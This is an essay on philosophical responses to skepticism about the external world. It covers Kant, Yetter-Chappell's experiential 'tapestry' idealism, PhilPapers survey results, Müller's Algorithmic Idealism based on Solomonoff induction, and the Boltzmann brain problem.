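Kant's transcendental idealism is a compromise with the skeptic. Kant held that space and time are the forms in which human beings perceive things, and that things are not in space or time apart from us. The cup in space is therefore an appearance, and people can know a good deal about it. But Kant agrees with the skeptic that they cannot know the thing in itself, meaning the thing as it is apart from how human beings perceive it.

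Interpreters disagree about whether these are two sets of objects (the two-worlds reading) or the same objects considered in two ways (the one-world reading). In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 45 per cent of the 722 who answered this question accepted or leaned toward the one-world reading and 35 per cent the two-worlds reading. On the two-worlds reading, the cup is something like a collection of appearances, and Kant faces the question about the closed fridge. On the one-world reading, the cup exists whether or not anyone perceives it, but it has a shape and a location only in relation to perceivers like us.

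On either reading, Kant's theory guarantees at most that whatever people perceive will fit a general framework of lasting objects in space, not that the woman in the kitchen is seeing a cup now.

### A world of experiences from every perspective

In *The View from Everywhere*, Yetter-Chappell (2025) tries to keep Berkeley's account of the world without his God. She asks which features of God a cake in the fridge depends on. It seems to need only his sensory experiences of the cake and the relations that hold them together, not his goodness, plans or beliefs. Subtracting everything else leaves a vast unity of experience that includes everything from every perspective. She compares this unity to a tapestry and identifies it with the physical world.

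The relations that hold the tapestry together are familiar from our own experience. Someone who sees daffodils, feels the wind and hears a bird has a single experience that includes all three, unlike three people who each notice one of them. The yellow she sees seems to belong with the trumpet shape, not with the bark of the tree behind it. The flower appears above its stem, and one note of the birdsong comes before the next. Yetter-Chappell thinks these same relations make the yellow really belong to the daffodil, put the flower above the stem and unite everything in one world.

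A bee sees ultraviolet stripes on the daffodil, and someone with inverted colour vision would see it as purple. Since she finds no good reason to favour one kind of perceiver, she counts all these colours as real. But nothing can be both yellow all over and purple all over. She therefore says that the daffodil is yellow from one perspective and purple from another, where a perspective includes the kind of perceiver as well as the position. This is no more contradictory than a coin looking round from here and oval from there.

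Not every possible experience belongs to the daffodil. If someone felt dizzy whenever she saw one, the dizziness would not be part of the flower. So the theory needs a way to determine which experiences belong. Yetter-Chappell acknowledges that it would be circular to define accurate experiences as the ones in the tapestry and then say that the tapestry contains the accurate ones. She relies on an independent, intuitive sense of which experiences are accurate, and uses how the world seems as a guide to what the tapestry contains. This is a reasonable way to describe a world that might be ours, but it assumes much of what the skeptic questions.

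### Laws and molecules

In this theory, the laws of nature are the ones physicists have found. According to the law of conservation of energy, the energy of an isolated system, defined roughly as its capacity to do work, stays the same. This leaves open what the system consists of, so Yetter-Chappell thinks the law can govern a tapestry of experiences as well as matter.

The tapestry also contains experiences of molecules and atoms, like those someone would have through a powerful enough microscope. These do not combine to make the yellow of the daffodil, since it is hard to see how colourless experiences could. She proposes extra laws by which small-scale things give rise to the colours and textures people see and feel, much as dualists suppose that brains give rise to experiences.

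She worries most about the number of laws the tapestry might require. When lightning sets a tree on fire, the tree changes from every perspective at once. For a materialist, one physical event explains all the changes in how the tree looks. In the tapestry, the looks themselves are basic, so something has to make them change together. If each perspective had its own laws, there would be an enormous number of them, and their agreement would seem miraculous.

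She answers that the relations within the tapestry may explain why the perspectives change together. A line that divides the blue of a blue circle in half also divides the circle. Similarly, a change in one perspective on the tree might bring all the others with it. This explanation works well for the circle, where the colour and the shape fill the same area. It is less convincing for perspectives on a tree from opposite sides, because they have no part in common. The lightning may leave a scar on one side that is invisible from the other, so a change in one perspective does not determine what happens to the rest. She also suggests higher-order laws that coordinate the other laws, which she finds less elegant but which would make their agreement less mysterious.

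### Perception as sharing

The theory's account of perception is its most distinctive part. When the woman sees that her cup is blue, the blue as it looks from her position is part of the cup. It also becomes part of her mind, so one experience belongs to two unities. When she hallucinates a dagger beside the cup, the experience of the dagger belongs only to her mind.

Laws that connect brains with experiences determine whether a person sees a cup or hallucinates one. If a cup affects her brain in the right way, the laws join a piece of the tapestry to her mind. If her brain is in the same state when no cup is there, the laws produce a new experience, exactly like the first in quality but not part of anything else. The view resembles disjunctivism, which holds that the cup itself is part of the experience of someone who sees it.

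The perceiver's mind must be able to share the blue of the cup without sharing everything else in the tapestry. So it must be possible for one experience to be united in consciousness with two others that are not united with each other. In the same way, a house in a terrace shares a wall with the house on each side, but those two houses do not share a wall with each other. Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne argue that two experiences united with a third must be united with each other. Yetter-Chappell rejects their arguments. If they are right, her account of perception fails, though her idea of the tapestry might survive.

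She thinks only idealists can make sense of direct contact with things. Some realists say that a material flower is literally part of the experience of someone who sees it, but she cannot see how such a flower could be part of a mind. One could count the flower and the brain state together as "the experience", but if a brain state that a flower causes does not reveal the flower, it is hard to see how counting the flower as part of the experience could help.

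Realists can reply that seeing is a relation between a person and a flower. Someone can own a field without the field being inside her, and perhaps she can be aware of a flower in a similar way. Yetter-Chappell fairly objects that this does not explain why the relation makes the person aware of the flower. A car with a camera that detects pedestrians also stands in a relation to them, but it is not aware of anything. Her own explanation is that people are aware of the flower in whatever way they are aware of their own pains. That is simpler, but it relies on laws joining parts of the world to minds, and she does not explain those laws further.

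### Whether the tapestry needs a subject

Experiences normally belong to someone, which raises the question of who has the experiences in the tapestry. *The View from Everywhere* allows three answers: a cosmic mind in addition to the experiences, no subject at all, or a subject that is nothing over and above the experiences. Yetter-Chappell prefers the last, which she takes from Galen Strawson.

A critic who favours theism has since argued that this answer is unstable, because a subject to whom everything appears from every perspective at once seems too substantial to be just a way of describing the experiences. According to the critic, either it is a real subject, and the theory again includes something like a God, or it does not really have the experiences.

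It isn't clear why the size of the bundle should matter. If a human subject can be just a bundle of united experiences, as Hume thought, a bigger bundle can apparently have a subject of the same kind. If a human subject can't be just a bundle, the theory of the thin subject was already wrong about people. The critic could say that something else, such as a brain, unites a person's experiences, and that nothing can do this for the tapestry because brains are part of it. But Yetter-Chappell treats unity as a basic relation among experiences, and the critic proposes a subject whose unity is also basic, so it is hard to see which view leaves less unexplained.

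The critic has a better objection about arrangement. Laws of nature describe how one state of the world leads to the next, but they don't explain why these colours belong with these shapes at a given moment. Theists can say that God perceives them together because he intends a world. A defender of the tapestry can answer that materialists have the same problem. Laws and earlier states explain where the leaves are today, but not how everything was arranged to begin with, and most materialists are content to leave that unexplained. Theists can explain the arrangement if they can say why God would intend this world and not another, which requires premises about what God wants. So the objection shows that theism could explain more by assuming more, but not that a world of experiences needs a God.

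Ramm (2021), in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, avoids a single cosmic subject in another way, by proposing that everything has one or more conscious perspectives, so that the world is real without God. His main evidence is that things always appear within his field of consciousness. This is weak support. Everything in a person's photographs was once in front of a camera, but that is no reason to think that everything in the world has been.

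### The same experience in a dream

All these theories have to distinguish a real table from a hallucinated one. For Berkeley, both are collections of ideas, but of different sorts. If the table is real, a person who walks around it will see its other side, and if she reaches out, she will feel it. If she is hallucinating, some of these things will not happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reopens the gap. A table includes much more than any one experience of it, so someone's present experience seems to leave open whether it is part of a table or part of a hallucination. Unless the dogmatists are right, she needs some reason to trust that experience before she is justified in believing that there is a table.

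The tapestry does not close this gap either. When the woman sees the cup, her experience is part of the tapestry, but an exactly similar experience could be hers alone, and she cannot tell by looking harder which kind she has. Yetter-Chappell concedes in a footnote that idealists can answer skepticism no better than a realist who follows Moore.

Hume objected that nobody can learn what causes experiences, because nobody observes anything but experiences. Idealism helps answer him. If a table consists of experiences, people do observe parts of it, and they can learn by ordinary induction that a certain look usually goes with a solid feel. But a realist can learn the same pattern and use it to find out whether she is dreaming. The idealist has an advantage when they go beyond such patterns, because she infers only unperceived experiences, which are more of a kind of thing she already knows,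 while the realist infers matter, which nobody has ever observed apart from experience.

### Comparing the starting points

| | Starts from | Other minds | Unperceived things | Order | Accuracy of this experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Her own experiences | Rejects them | Rejects them | Leaves it unexplained | Needs only its links with her other experiences |
| Berkeleyan | Her own mind and its ideas | Must add them | Adds God, who perceives them or would show them to us | Adds God's steady will | Must add it |
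| Non-theistic idealist | Her own experiences and their unity | Must add them | Adds experiences from every perspective | Adds laws of nature and laws that link brains with experiences | Must add it |
| Indirect realist | Her own experiences | Must add them | Adds matter | Adds laws of nature | Must add it |
| Direct realist | The things she sees, when she sees them | Must add them | Adds that they persist unseen | Adds laws of nature | Must add that she is seeing, not hallucinating |

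A direct realist may say that the last column requires too much of her, because seeing a cup is already a good enough reason to believe in it. But the others, except the solipsist, can make a similar claim if they accept dogmatism. Whether someone needs a separate reason to trust her experience depends on her theory of justification, and her view of what cups are does not settle it.

The solipsist assumes the least about what exists, but to predict anything she still has to trust her memory and expect future experiences to be like past ones. The other idealists assume about as much as realists do. Yetter-Chappell's tapestry exists whether or not any of us experience it, so she accepts the existence premise. She also needs the reliability premise, since most of what people seem to see must belong to the tapestry.

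Idealists often say that they need fewer kinds of things. Yetter-Chappell admits that her pencil is enormously more complicated than a materialist's, because it includes every look and feel of the pencil. She borrows David Lewis's reply that he was asking people to believe in more things of a familiar kind, not in a new kind of thing. This is a good reply to dualists, who believe in both matter and experiences, but it does not work against physicalists, who think that experiences are physical processes and so also believe in only one kind of thing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Graham Oppy argues against idealism on the ground that naturalism is simpler. If physics can account for experience, he seems to be right, because the idealist also needs laws that join parts of the tapestry to minds. If it cannot, idealism may be simpler than any theory that keeps matter and adds experience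 to it.

Idealism offers a much stronger form of the resemblance premise than most realists can accept. Locke thought nothing in a violet resembles the blue people see, whereas Yetter-Chappell thinks the blue they see is part of the violet. She argues that if a world is as it appears and people can know it directly, it has an advantage over other worlds that would seem the same to us.

This advantage probably does not make such a world more likely to be ours. Materialists can explain why a daffodil looks yellow without supposing that the yellow we see is in the flower. If both theories predict the look equally well, it favours neither. A dogmatist might reply that her evidence is that the flower is yellow, not merely that it looks yellow. A theory that makes the flower yellow in just that sense would then fit her evidence better, but she would already have trusted her experience. Yetter-Chappell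 says there is no conclusive argument for idealism, and according to *Helen interviewed on Idealism* (2021), she was only about 30 per cent confident in it. She wanted to persuade people to take it more seriously.

### How philosophers divide

The 2020 PhilPapers survey went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Of the 1,764 who answered the question about the external world, about 79.5 per cent accepted or leaned toward non-skeptical realism, 6.6 per cent toward idealism and 5.4 per cent toward skepticism, while 11.6 per cent gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100 because people could endorse more than one view. About 117 people chose idealism, and 21 of them also endorsed something else. This is not surprising, since someone with Yetter-Chappell's theory might call herself both an idealist and a realist.

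The survey also asked which response to skepticism about the external world is strongest, and 931 people answered.

| Response | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic: trusting the senses is justified in practice | 22.8% |
| Abductive: an external world best explains experience | 22.1% |
| Epistemic externalist: justification or knowledge can depend on facts the believer need not know, such as her reliability | 18.9% |
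| Dogmatist: experience justifies belief by itself | 13.4% |
| Contextualist: what counts as knowing depends on the standards in a conversation | 10.7% |
| Semantic externalist: a lifelong brain in a vat could not mean what we mean by "vat" | 8.4% |
| Other | 26.8% |

Nearly four in five of the philosophers surveyed accept non-skeptical realism, but no single response to the skeptic has the support of even a quarter. Votes do not settle the question, and philosophers who complete a survey may not be typical.

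## Algorithmic Idealism, a mathematical theory that starts from the observer

Yetter-Chappell's idealism takes the laws of physics as given and adds further laws. Markus Müller, a physicist in Vienna, has tried to assume less. His theory, Algorithmic Idealism, starts with observers and a rule for what each will observe next. He uses it to argue that observers can expect to find themselves in what looks like a world with simple laws. Because the theory is mathematical, its assumptions are unusually easy to see.

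McQueen and Müller (2026) debate Algorithmic Idealism in *Realism about the external world*. Before criticising the theory, Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher and a realist, had to state its strongest version in his own words while Müller checked that he had understood it.

### The two postulates

1. At any moment, a person is a "self state", which is an abstract pattern. Everything there is to say about her at that moment, including about her past and future, depends only on this pattern.
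2. A person in one self state now will be in another one next. Which one is a matter of chance, and the chances are those that a universal method of induction would give.

The self state of the woman in the kitchen includes what she is experiencing and what she remembers, consciously or not. It does not include the craters on the far side of the moon, unless she has seen a photograph of them. Many philosophers already think that a mind is a pattern, but they usually mean the pattern in a particular brain at a particular place. Müller leaves out the brain and the place, writing, "You are an unembedded pattern."

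Self states are abstract, like numbers, and most are not conscious. Müller (2026) says in *Algorithmic Idealism* that the theory is not really a form of idealism. It is idealist in the sense used here, because it makes reality out of first-person states, but it has little in common with Berkeley's world of ideas.

The chances in the second postulate are not anyone's opinions. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a high chance of being in a falling state next, even if it is too simple to expect anything.

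### Universal induction

Induction means predicting the future by extending patterns from the past. Müller uses an exact version, Solomonoff induction. Suppose someone is watching a string of 0s and 1s appear and wants to predict the next digit. She imagines a computer that can run any program, and writes its programs by tossing a coin for each digit. A particular 10-digit program has about a one in a thousand chance of coming up, and a 20-digit program about one in a million. She keeps only the programs whose output begins with the digits she has seen, and weights what each prints next by that program's chance of coming up, so shorter programs count for more.

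Suppose a 20-digit program prints 1s for ever, and a 30-digit program prints a thousand 1s and then only 0s. After the observer has seen a thousand 1s, both programs fit, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight, so she should be nearly certain that the next digit will be 1. With all possible programs included, the chance of a 0 after n 1s is usually of the order of 1/n, so it shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

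The method also works when the digits are partly random. Programs can use extra coin tosses as they run, so a short program can imitate a fair coin even though the output has no pattern. If the digits come from any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the method's predictions will almost certainly approach the true probabilities in the long run.

In Müller's simplest version of the theory, the bit model, a self state is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each new moment adds one digit. Solomonoff induction is normally a way of guessing what some unknown process will do, but in the bit model there is no separate process to guess. The woman's next digit is 1 with exactly the probability Solomonoff induction assigns to it.

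### How a world appears

Müller's main theorem concerns worlds whose laws a computer could calculate. Take any such world, W, together with a rule that picks out one observer in it. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates this observer's states with the right probabilities. Then

P(a person's chances approach those of the observer in W) ≥ 2^(−K)

If K is 10, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024. If K is 1,000, the theorem guarantees only about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The guaranteed minimum is higher for simpler worlds because coin tosses are more likely to produce a given short program than a given long one. If the person's digits are typical of W, Solomonoff induction will eventually predict what the laws of W predict, and in this theory those predictions are the chances of her next digits.

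She can then predict her experiences by imagining that she lives in W. The program for W computes much more than her own state, perhaps including a cup, a friend, and a falling brick. If she uses the laws to work out what happened earlier, she will tend to reach simpler and simpler states, because the computation began with a short program. Müller compares the start of the computation to the Big Bang.

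The theorem does not show that everyone will end up with a lawful world. The probability it guarantees for any particular world may be tiny, and Müller says he does not know whether a person's chances are certain to approach those of some world, though he goes on to assume that they do. He has also proved a weaker result, that if a computer can check for a regularity, and the regularity has held at every step for long enough, it will very probably continue.

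The theorem also leaves open whether there is an external world. It shows what follows if the two postulates are true, and a realist can accept the proof without accepting the postulates. The realist will say that the woman's experiences are like those of someone in a lawful world because the woman is in one. According to Müller, no machine is running the program for W, and computations like this are "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". He concludes that the world is not fundamental, but not that it is unreal.

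Even so, the theorem improves on phenomenalism, which had to accept the order of possible experiences as a basic fact. Müller can say that orderly futures are likelier because they are simpler, but only by making a preference for simplicity a law of nature.

The theorem also does not establish the reliability premise, since W might be a world in which the observer is a brain in a vat. McQueen and Müller agree that a person's conscious experience may suggest an ordinary life while the rest of her self state does not. She may later be surprised, for example by hearing that everything around her was a simulation.

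### When two people share a world

Suppose the woman seems to live in W, and her friend's brain is part of W. From the laws of W she can work out the chance that she will see her friend watch the sun rise tomorrow. The second postulate gives the chance that the friend's own self state will be followed by one of watching the sun rise. For a realist these chances are the same, but Müller has to prove that they agree.

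He proves that they converge as the friend's string of digits grows, provided that it grows forever and never loses any digits. He also argues, without a full proof, that they are already close once the friend's state is much more complex than the laws of W together with a rule for finding the friend there. If the laws and the rule take a few thousand digits and the friend's state takes billions, the state contains ample evidence of W, so universal induction will predict what W's laws predict.

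If the friend's state is too simple, the two chances can be very different. Müller calls such an observer a probabilistic zombie. The woman would see her friend sip tea while the friend's own next state was probably something else. Unlike the zombies in other philosophical discussions, this friend could be conscious. Müller thinks the people we ordinarily meet are complex enough not to be zombies in his sense.

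This gives the theory an unusual answer to the problem of other minds. The first postulate includes every possible self state, so the friend's state is as real as the woman's. But it takes a proof to show that the friend's life goes as the woman sees it go. The theory does not specify which self states are conscious, so it leaves open whether the friend is.

Two people's worlds can also diverge at death. If a meteorite kills the friend, the friend's string stops growing in W, but the second postulate requires every self state to have a successor. So the friend must go on to some other state, in which W no longer matters. Müller thinks the details of this are probably an artefact of the bit model, in which nobody forgets anything.

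Müller's conclusion about computer simulations may be harder to accept. If a simulation receives no input from outside, the chances of what the people in it will experience next are a mathematical fact, and would be the same if nobody ran the program. He infers that running the simulation harms nobody, even if the people in it suffer, just as watching a documentary about a war does not hurt the soldiers. Anyone who thinks the suffering begins when the computer starts has a reason to reject the first postulate.

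### Boltzmann brains

The theory is most persuasive in its treatment of a problem from cosmology. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, trace the problem to Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested that the universe we see began as a chance fluctuation out of disorder. Arthur Eddington pointed out that much smaller fluctuations, just large enough to produce a thinking observer, would be far more common. Such an observer, called a Boltzmann brain, comes together by chance with a complete set of false memories and usually soon falls apart.

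In some models, the universe lasts so long that Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Some of these brains would have exactly the woman's experiences and memories, so it seems she should conclude that she is almost certainly one of them. Unlike the demon, this skeptical hypothesis comes from physics that people have other reasons to take seriously.

Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, explains why a scientist cannot test by observation whether she is a chance fluctuation. She could detect the radiation left over from the Big Bang, wait a second, and detect it again. If the radiation were a chance fluctuation, it should have disappeared by the second check. But in a universe full of fluctuations, most observers who remember checking twice are fluctuations too, and their memories of checking formed by chance along with them.

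Carroll answers that the belief is "cognitively unstable", a phrase he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If the woman believes she is a Boltzmann brain because of what she knows about physics, she has to conclude that this knowledge got into her head by chance. She then has no reason to trust it, and so no reason to think she is a Boltzmann brain. Carroll recognises that this does not show that she isn't one. He recommends giving a prior probability of zero, or very nearly zero, to any cosmology in which such observers dominate.

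He prefers this to the simpler argument that we would probably be Boltzmann brains if the cosmology were true, and that we plainly aren't. That argument treats each of us as a random choice from all observers, an assumption that supports conclusions it shouldn't. Suppose biologists thought there was an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures live on Jupiter. By the same reasoning, the fact that we are human would lower that chance to less than 1 per cent before anyone had looked at Jupiter.

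In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) finds it disturbing to need a special principle and thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough. One could argue that most Boltzmann brains have jumbled experiences, so an orderly experience is strong evidence against a universe full of them. But Carroll thinks the woman should compare herself only with observers who have all the same data, and in such a universe most of those observers would still be fluctuations.

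I think Carroll is right that the physics cannot support the conclusion, but his remedy is less satisfying. He gives a cosmology a low prior because believing it would be disastrous for reasoning, which is a practical reason and not evidence that the cosmology is false.

### Müller's answer

Müller thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the woman is an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain, because she is her self state, and many brains of both kinds represent it. Similarly, the number five is not the fingers of either hand, although each hand has five.

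She can still ask what will happen to her next. According to the second postulate, the answer depends only on how simple a program could produce her present state and what it would produce next, even if one ordinary brain and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains represent that state. Counting the brains would instead suggest that she is 10⁹⁰ times as likely to see chaos next as to see the kitchen.

Consider three rules for finding her state in such a universe.

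- Follow a certain person on a certain planet. This rule is fairly short, and a life like hers is a reasonably typical result of it.
- Pick out chance fluctuations at random. This is short too, but it would almost never produce exactly her life.
- Look for a fluctuation that matches her life in every detail. This is certain to produce her life, but the rule has to contain a complete description of it, so it is extremely long.

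The rule about the planet therefore has by far the most weight, so she should expect her experiences to continue as normal. Huemer made a similar point about the deceiver who copies the real world.

Carroll rejects the cosmology, while Müller rejects only the inference from it. If Müller is right, cosmologists cannot rule out a model on the grounds that it contains too many Boltzmann brains. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), a commentary on the theory, cautions that this does not remove the problem from cosmology altogether. It also notes that cosmology alone does not imply that the woman is probably a Boltzmann brain. That conclusion needs an extra principle, such as that she should consider herself equally likely to be any observer who shares her state. A realist can reject this principle without becoming an idealist, but must then say what the woman should expect instead.

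### Whose chances are they?

McQueen objects that it is unclear what the chances in the second postulate are chances of. They are supposed to be the chances that someone in one state will be in another state next, so there has to be someone who passes from one state to the other. Drawing on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity, McQueen thinks Müller has two options and that neither works.

Selves might exist in addition to self states and jump from one state to another, like souls moving between bodies. There would then be a definite number of selves, which conflicts with Müller's claim that there is no counting them. Also, if the woman were talking to someone whose self made an unlikely jump into a Boltzmann brain's state, she would notice nothing, and it is unclear whom she would be talking to afterwards.

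The other option is that a self is just a series of connected states. But realists connect a person's states by their places in space and time, and Müller's states have none. The contents of the states don't pick out one series either. After the state of reading a sentence, the next state could be reading the following sentence, rereading the same one, or throwing the page away. And if a self were defined as the most probable series, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

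Müller replies that physicists use quantum theory very successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. His own probabilities describe what a person should expect, and he treats the question "What will happen to me next?" as basic, without defining "me". He adds that this lets him answer questions that Parfit's view leaves open. Suppose a machine repeatedly duplicates Alice and shows the copies different things. All the copies are conscious and remember being Alice, so he doesn't need to posit souls, but he can still tell Alice beforehand what she should expect to see.

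Some copies will have seen things that were very improbable under the theory, and may conclude that it is false. Müller says that Alice is very unlikely to end up in their position. But those copies will certainly exist, and McQueen asked what it means for Alice to become one copy rather than another. Müller has explained how to use the probabilities, but not what they are probabilities of. This may be enough for a physicist, but the comparison with quantum theory is weaker than it looks, as he and McQueen both recognise. Anyone can check quantum probabilities by repeating an experiment and counting the results, whereas no outside observer could count how often Alice "became" a particular copy.

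### Traces of the surroundings

McQueen also doubts Müller's answer about Boltzmann brains. The insect's self state includes traces of the table's edge that the insect has not noticed. By the same reasoning, a Boltzmann brain's self state might include traces of the surrounding chaos, for example in the brain's outer layers. Disintegration would then be a predictable next step, and so a likely one. Müller could exclude such traces from the self state, but McQueen thinks this would be ad hoc.

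Müller accepts that disintegration would be likely if the traces were there. But he argues that they almost never are, because the vast majority of Boltzmann brains came together independently of their surroundings. Even if you knew everything about such a brain, you would know almost nothing about the radiation about to hit it. An ordinary brain, by contrast, has been interacting with its surroundings for years.

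This is a good reply about typical Boltzmann brains, but it relies on what most of them are like, and the theory was supposed to make their numbers irrelevant. The woman knows only the conscious part of her self state. Many complete states are compatible with that part, including some with traces of chaos. The second postulate gives her chances only once her complete state is fixed, so it doesn't determine how confident she should be that she is in one of these states rather than another.

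McQueen and Müller agree that this is a gap and that Müller needs to explain his probabilities further, though neither concession requires him to change the postulates. Their companion paper, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), counts a collaboration as a success if the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument meets an objection, or if the defender admits that the theory needs new ideas. They judge their own a success by this standard, although McQueen remains a realist and Müller still defends the theory.

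### What replaces the external world

Müller says that he relies on a weaker assumption than the existence of a physical world, namely "that induction is possible". This is fair in one respect, because science needs induction anyway, and a realist who wants to predict anything has to trust it as well as believe in a world. But Müller has to assume much more about induction than the realist does. He has to say that it gives the correct chances for every observer in every situation, including after death and in a simulation, while the realist need only say that it works in the world we live in.

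Experience cannot establish this, because the woman's experience so far could have been exactly the same if the second postulate were false and all patterns were going to end tomorrow. Müller's evidence is that the theory predicts the appearance of a simple, lawful world, which is what we see. This favours it over theories that make such order surprising, but not over realism with simple laws, which predicts the same thing.

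The theory also assumes that a person's state at a moment is a finite pattern. The bit model adds that each state contains a full record of all the earlier ones, so a person's record of her past states cannot be wrong. That would answer doubts about memory, but Müller calls the assumption unrealistic and is trying to replace it.

The theory still includes an external world, since the other self states and the law of chances would exist without the woman. But she gives up the belief that a physical world is fundamental.

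She also has to choose a computer, because how short a program is depends on the machine that runs it. On some machines the program for "a thousand 1s and then 0s" is shorter than the one for "always 1". The difference between any two universal machines is limited, because each can simulate the other with a translation program of fixed length, so in a lawful world they all lead to the same predictions in the long run. Müller doesn't think that any machine is the correct one. He lets people choose any machine as long as they keep to it, and counts as predictions of the theory only those that hold for all of them. He compares this with the step from Newton's physics to quantum theory. Newton's laws fix what will happen, quantum theory fixes only the probabilities, and his theory fixes only a family of probabilities.

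This is a reasonable policy for claims about the long run, but the woman wants to know whether she will see the kitchen or chaos in the next minute. Müller acknowledges that, for a single state, the choice of machine can make the probability of the next digit almost anything. Someone could pick a machine on which a very short program produces her whole life followed by chaos. Müller's answer about Boltzmann brains therefore holds only if we ignore machines designed to give the opposite result.

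Nelson Goodman's riddle about induction raises the same difficulty. Suppose "grue" means green until a certain future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue, so to predict that emeralds will still be green after that date, we must already regard green as the more natural property. Newman's objection to Russell led to a similar point about relations. Müller does not start from a physical world, but to predict tomorrow's experiences he still needs some descriptions of experience to be more natural than others.
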